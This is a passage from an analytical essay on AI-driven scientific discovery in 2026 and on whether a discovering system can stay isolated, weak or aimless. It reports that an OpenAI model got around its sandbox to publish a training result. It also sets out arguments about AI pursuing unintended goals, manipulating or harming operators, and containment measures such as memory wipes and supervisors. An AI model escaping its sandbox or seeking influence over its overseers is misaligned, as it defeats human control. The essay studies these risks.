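where *t* is the time needed to finish the proof once one has the hint. "Look for a counterexample" might cost one digit, or somewhat more because hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. Sawin proposed a longer hint about using number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the total is fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem of Erdős's.

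A short hint matters for Benson-Tilsen's argument because it suggests that most of what the model needed was already in the mathematical literature. If so, the training procedure had to supply less that was new. But a short hint can still be hard to find. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who studied the disproof could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but that without the model's proof nobody would have had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

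People contributed little to the original discovery. OpenAI's staff gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it produced the mathematics of the proof in one attempt. People then improved the presentation with another AI tool, and outside mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later check in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes only two earlier theorems. According to Arul Shankar, the model's written reasoning moved quickly through a wide range of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

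The evidence on whether the idea works elsewhere is mixed. Sawin tried to apply it to two related problems, counting distinct distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions. He found serious obstacles in both, because each prime contributes much less there. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the disproof with inspiring further work in both fields. Benson-Tilsen's test requires that the model itself be able to use the idea, though, and other people's ability to use it doesn't show that.

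### Other discoveries of 2026

Gowers at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved that it had actually found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine finding one through many attempts and some luck, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Five months later, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture says that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are far less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians had already proved it in two dimensions, and the model proved it in all dimensions.

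Yang Liang (2026), reporting for the Chinese site DoNews, says the key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation. This seems closer to forming a new concept than to combining old ones, though that will depend on whether mathematicians can use the equation for anything else. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, but this is not an independent use of the equation because the conjecture follows from local smoothing. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI consulted outside experts about how to release the proof, then published it as the model had written it.

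The linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees also belongs on the lowest step of the ladder. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a way to find one that uses no randomness and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best earlier method without randomness came extremely close to that speed, and that a method using random choices had already reached it. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) present a method that meets both requirements in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and say that they checked the result, then simplified and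 clarified it.

Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapted part of their method to show that fewer than 5.824 comparisons per link are always enough, down from 944 in an earlier analysis. Zadeh also proved that some networks require more than 1.641 comparisons per link. This is a fairly weak form of transfer because the method was reused on the same problem, but it came within days.

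Like proofs, the calculations in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) start from a given theory and require no new data. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. People had chosen the questions, made them precise and worked out answers to compare with the model's. The model found errors in some of the human solutions, and several of its answers first marked wrong turned out to be right. The results were new, but the questions already supplied most of the concepts behind them.

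OpenAI's protein designs come closer to new understanding, because each design is a hypothesis that a particular molecule will bind to a particular target. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11 per cent of the designs worked. People chose the targets and tested the proteins. Because most of the designs failed, finding out which hypotheses were true depended heavily on those tests.

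Other AI systems have drawn hypotheses from existing data. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents that took 32 minutes to analyse experiments on millions of mouse brain cells. The agents compared the published literature with the effects of disrupting different genes and identified possible biological mechanisms, which scientists still had to test.

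The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture has also done experimental work, though only on a computer. OpenAI gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It developed a new schedule for shrinking the weight updates towards the end of training. The discovery spread when the model got around its sandbox and published the result. Other participants then used the schedule to set a series of records, as did Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different company. However, none of these discoveries came from an AI system that ran its own physical experiments over months.

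### Results that nobody understands yet

Some of these systems have produced knowledge faster than people can absorb it. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the company's papers spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its crucial step without comment. The paper has a Lean proof, but Yuen writes that this "doesn't give me any understanding." OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* likewise describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data".

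Benson-Tilsen accepts that people can benefit from understanding they do not have, just as someone who knows nothing about pipes can hire a plumber. A laboratory could likewise use a checked result without understanding its proof. But it would then rely on the system, or on later work by people, to find out what else the result makes possible.

### Comparing discovery with inertness

Isolation is a greater obstacle higher up the ladder. A system can look for a proof without outside access, and staff can copy existing data into its sandbox. But physical experiments require somebody to act on the system's suggestions, even if the system never has direct access to the equipment.

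The table compares the systems with the three kinds of inertness. The general-purpose models have broad abilities and pursue whatever task people set, so they are neither weak nor clearly aimless. This is only weak evidence for the supposed trade-off between inertness and discovery, because companies build these models for many purposes and their discoveries may not have required such broad abilities. The protein-structure predictor in the last row produces new and useful knowledge but cannot, on its own, apply what it has learned to a different kind of question.

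| System and discovery | Isolated? | Weak? | Aimless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model: unit distance disproof | No; it got around its sandbox in other work | No | No; it sought new routes when blocked |
| OpenAI's model: local smoothing proof | Not required to be connected, since a proof needs no outside access | No | Not within the task |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: spanning-tree algorithm | No; outside researchers use it, and it can search the internet | No | Not within the task |
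| GPT-6 Astra: physics calculations | Not required to be connected for the calculations | No | Not within the task |
| GPT-6 models: protein designs | No; people make and test the designs | No | Not within the task |
| Protein-structure predictor: folded shapes | No; chemists act on its predictions | Not within its specialty | Yes, as far as the outside world is concerned |

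## Whether understanding is gained in training or in use

Benson-Tilsen's dilemma raises different worries depending on whether a system gains new understanding in training or in use. To apply it to a real system, we have to find where the new idea entered. That point differs among four designs: sampling a base model many times, training a model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, placing a frozen model (one whose parameters no longer change) inside an evolutionary search, and letting a model keep training on the problem it is trying to solve. In each, the idea first appears as a lucky attempt that a verifier or scoring program picks out, but the designs make such attempts more likely in different ways.

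### Sampling a base model

In the simplest design, a base model writes many answers to the same problem and a verifier picks out any that are right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

because (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that they all fail. At *p* = 0.001 a single attempt is nearly hopeless, but a thousand attempts give 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent. If *p* is one in a billion, a thousand attempts give only one chance in a million. An even chance takes about 0.69/*p* attempts, which is 693 at *p* = 0.001 and 693 million at one in a billion.

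Such tiny probabilities are normal for hard problems, because many steps have to go right in the same attempt. The chance of success falls exponentially as the chain of reasoning gets longer, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the "Multiplicative Barrier". If a proof takes thirty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.5<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a billion. By Gowers's measure of difficulty, the model is missing a hint about 30 binary digits long.

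In this design, the new idea appears during use, when the model happens to write it down. The parameters stay the same and no attempt influences the next, so the system is no more capable after a million attempts than before the first. Neither the model nor the verifier can find anything alone, because the verifier can't write an answer and the model's output doesn't show which answer is right. These properties make it the most inert of the four designs. However, picking one answer out of a billion still steers the output toward whatever the verifier accepts.

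### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems starts from the same lucky attempts and makes those the verifier accepts more probable. If this raised the reliability of each step in the thirty-step proof from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of a complete proof would rise from one in a billion to 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4 per cent. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds would then be about 99 per cent. In this case, the partly trained model produces the new idea during training.

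Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates ability or only makes existing ability easier to draw out. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions. Each model had many attempts at the same problems, and a problem counted as solved if any of *k* attempts was right, a measure known as pass@*k*. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results. At 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in one mathematics test than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score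 from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but the score at 256 attempts fell.

Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises six of them to 90 per cent but lowers the other four to zero. The average single-attempt score rises from 5 to 54 per cent. But given a hundred attempts at each problem, the base model has a more than 99 per cent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can never solve more than six.

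Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read a base model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a test of simple arithmetic reasoning, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did clearly extend the range of problems a model could solve. But because it requires a stronger model, it can't help a laboratory that wants something no existing model understands.

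Several newer papers report similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of the model Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score at 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracks 60 low-level skills in agents that work by typing commands, and concludes that training mainly changed how they select and combine skills they already had.

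On the other side, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that the falling scores hide real gains. It reports that some problems a base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of gains than they appear, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, and then has a 23 per cent chance of solving it in another 256 attempts without any training. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which training only on the hardest group of problems raised the score at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

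*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a cleaner test by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models functions such as *f* and *g* separately but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, which they could also do in new settings. The paper also reports that Qin and colleagues found training mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve, while the models hit a "coverage wall" on more novel problems because their planning was weak. This may be partly because a problem on which every attempt fails gives the training program nothing to reinforce. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts, the number used in some of the experiments by Yue and colleagues, will produce a success less than 1 per cent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning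 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a sequence of problems leading up to the hard ones, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what to call a large change in *p*. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct answer given astronomically many attempts, so the claim that a base model "can already do it" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. If training raises the chance of finding a proof from one in a billion to 4 per cent, someone with unlimited attempts would call that sharpening, while someone limited to a thousand would call it a new ability.

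Whether a laboratory needs reinforcement learning therefore depends on how many attempts it can make. If the base model succeeds often enough to make the discovery within that number, the laboratory can skip reinforcement learning, and most of what the discovery required will have come from pre-training on fixed text. Otherwise, the partly trained model has to reach the discovery by trial and error, which is the situation that worries Benson-Tilsen. These experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't show which case applies to the discoveries of 2026. A laboratory can isolate the training in either case, but reinforcement learning makes the model better at getting results in general, and so less weak.

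### A frozen model inside an evolutionary search

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, leaves the model unchanged and stores its progress outside it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes using FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, each written as a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, with no three on a line. Three points are on a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. With two digits, the largest cap sets have four points, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. With eight digits, there are far too many possible sets to check one by one.

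FunSearch works as follows:

1. People write a scoring program and a skeleton, which builds a cap set by adding the point with the highest priority, skipping any point that would complete a line.
2. A language model receives two earlier versions of the function that sets the priorities and writes a new one.
3. The scoring program runs the new function and measures the resulting cap set.
4. A database stores every version that works, and the better ones are more likely to appear in later prompts.

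With eight digits, this produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so a team that stopped after ten runs would have missed it about three times out of four.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context and is best seen as a source of varied programs, some of which contain interesting ideas. The loop turns these into a discovery by keeping small improvements. For the thirty-step proof, a scoring program that could confirm each correct step would reduce the expected number of tries from about a billion to sixty, two for each step. This works only if the score rises with partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that proving theorems is beyond FunSearch because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof. That may be why the famous proofs of 2026 came from general-purpose models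 that reasoned through the whole problem.

FunSearch comes close to the harmless search program that Benson-Tilsen hoped for. Its algorithm is public, its model doesn't change, and its scoring program contains only the rules of a mathematical problem. The loop as a whole is outcome-directed, because a different scoring program would lead it to different functions. But like a chess engine, it has no information about anything outside the problem.

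It is less clear that FunSearch gained any understanding. In a related problem, about how fast cap sets can grow as the number of digits increases, it raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program it had found, noticed a symmetry, and restricted the search to symmetrical answers. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so more than four fifths of the total improvement came after people understood the program.

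AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses stronger models and lets them rewrite whole files of code. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Its best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers (matrices) using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve changed a standard search program 15 times, and the improved program found the 48-multiplication method, which uses complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removes the complex numbers and notes that other researchers had announced a similar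 result earlier.

Novikov and colleagues tested which part mattered by giving the models the same starting program every time instead of letting improvements accumulate. The results were significantly worse. They were also worse with only a small model, so both the loop that accumulates improvements and the model contribute to the discoveries. People contribute too, since the user typically supplies the scoring program, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The results depend little on secret methods, as *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

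Some of what these loops do is only small adjustment of existing programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases this equalled or beat the run's final result. Redesigning a program's structure was more likely to help than most other changes, but the models did it less often than they adjusted numbers. When the researchers reused the exact prompt that had led to a record, the new answers typically reached 76 per cent of the record score with a different program. This suggests that much of the advance was already in the material accumulated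 in the prompt. Each run lasted only 100 rounds, so longer searches may find more that is new.

AlphaEvolve is much less inert than FunSearch in practice, although the two loops are similar. One of the scheduling rules it found is used throughout Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Another result cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models inside AlphaEvolve, by 1 per cent. Benson-Tilsen's harmless search program was not supposed to improve itself. AlphaEvolve doesn't change its own model during a run, but a larger loop that includes Google's engineers and the next Gemini model does improve itself slightly. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has announced that the company also offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, who now decide what the search should aim for.

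### Training on the problem itself

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with reinforcement learning. Its method, TTT-Discover, starts with an open model from OpenAI that has already had ordinary training. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 answers, usually by improving on earlier ones, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters according to the scores. A run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

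Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

ln E[e<sup>*βR*</sup>]

where *R* is the reward, E averages over the model's answers, and a larger *β* gives the best answers more weight. Suppose *β* = 1, and compare a strategy that always scores 1 with one that scores 5 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. Ordinary training would prefer the safe strategy, because its average is 1 and the risky one's is 0.5. The new objective gives the safe strategy 1 and the risky one ln(0.9 + 0.1e<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 2.8.

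The researchers tested each ingredient separately in a contest to write the fastest code for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of the best program from each run. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model that keeps training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

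Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier attempts helped a great deal even with a frozen model, but only combining this with training beat the best human. The thirty-step proof shows why the two might work well together. Keeping each correct step cuts the expected number of tries to sixty, and making each step 90 per cent reliable cuts it further, to about 33.

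Other problems depended less on training during use. On a question from Erdős about dividing numbers into two sets so that no difference between a number in one and a number in the other occurs too often, TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But the frozen model also beat the previous record, reaching 0.380906 with the same number of independent attempts. TTT-Discover failed to set a record on some other problems. In its current form it also requires a score that varies continuously, so it can't learn from a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers.

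This design removes the distinction between training and use. By the time the model finds the answer, its parameters have changed up to 50 times since anyone tested it, so the laboratory would face both of Benson-Tilsen's worries at once. Yuksekgonul and colleagues include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but it applies to the model's answers to the problem at hand, so it doesn't directly prevent changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. The objective also makes errors in the scoring program more dangerous, because if a rare answer gets the highest score by exploiting an error, training will give that answer the most weight.

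However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the model is only a means to a solution. The laboratory could keep the solution and delete the changed parameters, so the model could not use what it had learned for anything else. But the model would also lose any general understanding that might have helped with the next disease.

### Replacing training with more attempts

A cautious laboratory might use its least trained model and compensate with more attempts. At TTT-Discover's price of about two cents an attempt, an even chance of finding a one-in-a-billion answer would cost roughly $14 million, which a large company could afford. But if the thirty-step proof had ten more steps, and the model still got each step right only half the time, the cost would be about a thousand times higher.

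The less trained model may even be the better choice if the verifier is good. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, and that reinforcement learning can eliminate those rare successes. Training a model to be reliable could therefore make it less useful for a search that needs only one success.

However, the verifier has to be extremely accurate. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a billion attempts should produce about one good answer. A verifier that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a million would also accept about a thousand bad ones. Software that checks formal proofs may be accurate enough, but many scoring programs aren't. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs from past coding contests on the contests' hidden tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted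 on at least 30 per cent of the problems, so better scores on the visible tests did not carry over to the hidden ones.

For a disease, the final verifier is an experiment, which is far slower and more expensive than running a program. If each of a system's drug candidates had an 11 per cent chance of working, the rate at which OpenAI's protein designs bound their targets, twenty independent tests would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If each had a one in a thousand chance, it would take 693 tests to have an even chance of a success. At one in a billion, no laboratory could run enough tests, so it would need a system that makes much better guesses because it knows more about the disease before the experiments begin. Repeated attempts can therefore replace much less training in biology than in mathematics, and a laboratory has to accept a stronger system to get the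 same chance of a discovery.

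## Whether discovery requires pursuing goals

The stronger system that a laboratory needs for biology may also have to pursue goals. Barnett and Gillen argue that any system capable of large-scale science must be outcome-directed. If they are right, the laboratory can't keep its system inert by building it without goals. A system that good at science wouldn't be weak either, so the laboratory would have to rely on isolation alone to contain it.

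By large-scale science they mean something like the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb, or a cure for cancer, on which thousands of people have already spent decades. Their argument has five main premises:

1. People can specify large-scale science only by its outcome, because nobody knows in advance which actions will achieve it.
2. The obstacles are new and varied, so nobody can store a strategy for each one beforehand.
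3. A system that overcomes them must therefore work out strategies as it goes and judge them by whether they lead to the outcome, which makes it outcome-directed.
4. The system must also learn new facts and skills, and it must direct this learning itself, because a person who directed it would become the bottleneck.
5. Training that rewards or corrects behaviour does not fix which outcome the system pursues.

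They conclude that a system with these abilities, built by current methods, will probably pursue an outcome nobody intended. They call a safe system unlikely under those methods, but not impossible. Only the last premise is about how developers train AI today. The others are about the task itself, so an argument that a safely contained system can't make discoveries would have to rely on those.

### Outcomes and obstacles

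Nobody knows the steps that would cure cancer, but it is easy to say what would count as a cure: a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. It therefore seems right to define the project by its outcome, but not everyone who works on it has to pursue that outcome. The managers of a drug programme want a cure, while a chemist on the programme may only want a molecule that binds to a certain protein. Similarly, a laboratory could keep the cure as its own aim and give its AI system only narrow tasks.

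Barnett and Gillen's answer depends on how much of the work the system does. They consider a system that speeds up research about thirtyfold. People would then do at most a thirtieth of the work, and the system would do the rest, almost certainly including deciding what to try next. They accept that AI can safely do easier jobs, such as writing fairly simple programs. Their premise is therefore convincing for a system that replaces most of a research team, but less convincing for one that assists the team.

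Researchers face many kinds of obstacles. A scientist may have to decide which side of a messy dispute has reliable data, and a rocket designer whose steel fails its tests may have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no facts determine what a researcher should do next. There are then 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible situations, and a system that relied on stored strategies would need one for each. A system that works out strategies as obstacles arise would need only 500 for a project that runs into 500 obstacles. It can also cope if a twenty-first fact turns out to matter, which would make many of the stored strategies useless.

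In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky similarly argued that pursuing even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour in a complicated world. He said a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because rules that produced the same behaviour without the goal would have to cover every complication in advance.

Chess engines seem to be a counterexample to the claim that a system able to overcome new obstacles is dangerous. An engine can't have stored a reply to every position it meets, so it must work some out, yet it is harmless because its aims don't extend beyond the board. *Chess bots do not have goals* denies, in its title, that such programs have goals at all.

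Barnett and Gillen could reply that chess repeatedly presents one kind of obstacle, whereas science demands a wide range of skills. Yudkowsky gave a related answer when Ngo asked what separates a human-level chess player from a system that could colonise the galaxy. He said that part of the difference is generality across domains, which comes from learning new ones. This reply defends the argument but limits the danger of outcome-directed behaviour to systems that have broad knowledge or can acquire it. Someone would then have to show that discovery requires breadth too.

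Mathematics is the hardest case for that claim. Barnett and Gillen count the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as large-scale science, and they suggest that a mathematical AI might need to invent new formalisms to explain its results to people. But a proof can be checked without an explanation, and AI systems have already produced many checked proofs that hardly anyone understands. A participant in the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals* guesses that the vast majority of theorem provers would be basically safe even under strong optimisation, depending on how they were built. A narrow prover could pursue proofs relentlessly and make real discoveries without having any information about the world outside mathematics.

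There may also be a way to act competently without choosing actions for their results. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that when a current language model writes a good step in a plan, it is nearly always because a person would have written something similar in that situation. To illustrate this, he guesses at a model's chances of proving a difficult theorem:

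| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10<sup>−50</sup> |
| After pre-training on text | 0.1 per cent |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI judgements | 1 per cent |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30 per cent |

Pre-training doubles the chance about log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>47</sup> ≈ 156 times, and everything afterwards doubles it only log<sub>2</sub> 300 ≈ 8 times. On these made-up but plausible figures, about 95 per cent of the doublings come from learning to predict what people write. A model that has learned to do this could use methods that people developed to pursue their goals without sharing those goals.

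Imitation can't fully explain a discovery, because nobody has written the new idea down. A verifier or scoring program often has to select it from many attempts based on their results. The premise that discovery is outcome-directed is therefore easiest to defend for the whole system of model, training program and verifier. The model alone might still be mostly imitating.

### Who directs the learning

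Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate integrals too complicated to work out directly. No earlier training could have included these methods. Barnett and Gillen give two more examples to show that scientists learn things whose value nobody could have foreseen.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered how the movement of ions (charged atoms) produces the electrical signals in nerve cells. They could do this because some squid have nerve fibres thick enough to take an electrode, which let them measure the voltage across the cell membrane. Someone listing what a system should learn about human nerves would have had little reason to include squid anatomy. The same difficulty arises in mathematics, without experiments. Newton and Leibniz connected integration, which includes finding the area under a curve, with differentiation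 in the seventeenth century. But a rigorous definition of integration required a theory of limits, and Bernhard Riemann gave such a definition only in the nineteenth.

To direct a system's learning, a person would have to understand the problem and know which skills the system lacked. Barnett and Gillen illustrate the difficulty with an AI research assistant that does four hours' worth of human work per assignment and speeds up research thirtyfold. In a twelve-hour day, a researcher would have to get through 360 hours' worth of work, or 90 assignments, which leaves eight minutes to read each result and set the next task. Before long, the researcher would be approving whatever the assistant suggested. Barnett and Gillen describe this as the system "using the human as a puppet", although they grant that the person might still block obviously harmful lessons.

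The laboratory could wipe the assistant's memory after each four-hour assignment to keep it from building up unapproved skills. The assistant would then spend most of each assignment catching up, like a physicist who had to join the Manhattan Project anew each time. If the laboratory let it keep its memory, it could make plans that extended well beyond a single assignment.

They call this a trade-off between usefulness and safety, and a standard formula for bottlenecks gives an idea of its size. If people keep a share *h* of the original work, and the system does the rest *s* times as fast, then

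overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If people do a tenth of the work and *s* = 30, research goes about 7.7 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast system couldn't make it more than ten times as fast. A laboratory can therefore leave people in charge of a tenth of the work if it accepts a sevenfold speed-up, but not if it insists on a thirtyfold one. Human direction slows discovery but doesn't make it impossible. Barnett and Gillen want speed partly because they expect less careful developers to build dangerous systems if the careful ones take too long. Competition may be a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that containment and discovery are incompatible.

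Their historical examples also support a weaker claim than the premise, that discoveries build on one another. Hodgkin and Huxley relied on an earlier observation about squid, and Riemann worked well over a century after Newton and Leibniz, but no single mind directed either sequence. A laboratory could copy this by using several AI systems and having people decide what passes between them, although individually harmless parts can still combine into something harmful.

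It might also ask a weaker, trusted AI system to supervise the learning at machine speed. Byrnes doubts this would work. If an AI has spent six months planning a new company, he argues, every decision draws on what it learned in that time. A supervisor that checked only one decision in a thousand would still have to learn nearly all of it, which is almost as much work as redoing the project. This is a serious problem where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. It matters less in mathematics, where a verifier can reject a false proof without retracing months of work, and in drug development, where a trial can at least show that a treatment has failed.

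Byrnes also writes that self-directed learning would have to include generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and continuing to build on them, as scientists do. He wrote in 2025 that public AI models did not do this to any significant degree, because what they worked out during a task didn't permanently change what they knew. TTT-Discover has since combined all three steps on single problems by training a model on its own attempts. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, so the system directed its learning only within limits they had set.

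### Shared abilities and human ambition

Yudkowsky's version of the argument rests on his view that skill at hard problems depends on deep patterns that apply across subjects. Evolution favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping flint axes and outwitting each other. It never selected for the ability to build nuclear reactors, but the resulting brains turned out to be able to build them and to prove theorems as well. He therefore expects that an AI system trained hard enough on proving theorems could also learn to manipulate people.

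Yudkowsky compared this to a program that only ever drives red cars. It may never have driven a blue car, and doesn't need to drive one to drive a red one, but its skill would work just as well on either. Engineers could in principle build a program that couldn't drive blue cars, but Yudkowsky claims that ordinary training would be unlikely to find such a program first, because driving doesn't depend on the car's colour.

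The comparison is about ability. A driver that could handle a blue car might never try to, and Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he said the danger arises if the system's thinking happens to get pointed that way. Something other than ability has to direct its thinking there.

Ngo thought that AI systems could advance much further in understanding than in agency, by which he meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. People have both, which he attributed largely to how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, and their societies rewarded those who gained power. Evolution did very little to make human brains good at science. An AI system trained mainly to answer questions and understand the world might therefore become much better than people at science while remaining worse at pursuing ambitions. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's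 language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning but did not stay coherent when it ran for long.

He also argued that genes pass on very little of what parents have learned, so each child has to work out the world again. This favoured general learners who could pursue goals in unfamiliar circumstances. Training a neural network stores knowledge directly in its weights, so in his view it needn't produce the same kind of mind. Yudkowsky agreed that this limit on inheritance had made people more agentic than they would otherwise have been, but he didn't think removing it would make a powerful system safe.

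Ngo and Yudkowsky tested their disagreement by considering a system that only writes plans for getting from a described situation to a given goal. Ngo distinguished this from an agent that tries to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky accepted that the planner might be somewhat safer, but said most of the danger would return if someone gave it the real world as its situation and carried out the plan, even though nothing inside the planner had changed. He thought the danger lay in the work itself, because any plan that reliably achieves something difficult has to steer events towards it, whoever or whatever carries it out.

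Ngo then asked whether training could make a planner spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on influencing the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would still be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Ngo's best response was to ask how much more reward such a system would gain by learning about people than by getting better at engineering. If it would gain very little, there should be no reason to expect training to teach it about people. Yudkowsky answered that people learned to build reactors without having been rewarded for building them. Ngo thought this had happened only because each human generation has to learn everything afresh, and they did not resolve the point.

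Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky could settle the dispute by argument, since it concerns what training will produce. Ngo's suggestion offers a way to test it. A laboratory could train two systems on the same engineering problems, only one in a setting where influencing people would raise its score, and compare what they learn about people. If both learned about people equally well, that would favour Yudkowsky's view.

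### Which outcome the system pursues

Even if discovery requires pursuing some outcome, that outcome need not be harmful. The last premise is that training can't ensure a harmless one, because different aims can produce identical behaviour throughout training. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI system that learns to run a factory. Influence over the employees helps it run the factory well, so it might come to value influence for its own sake. Nobody would notice the difference until the system had a chance to gain much more influence than the factory required.

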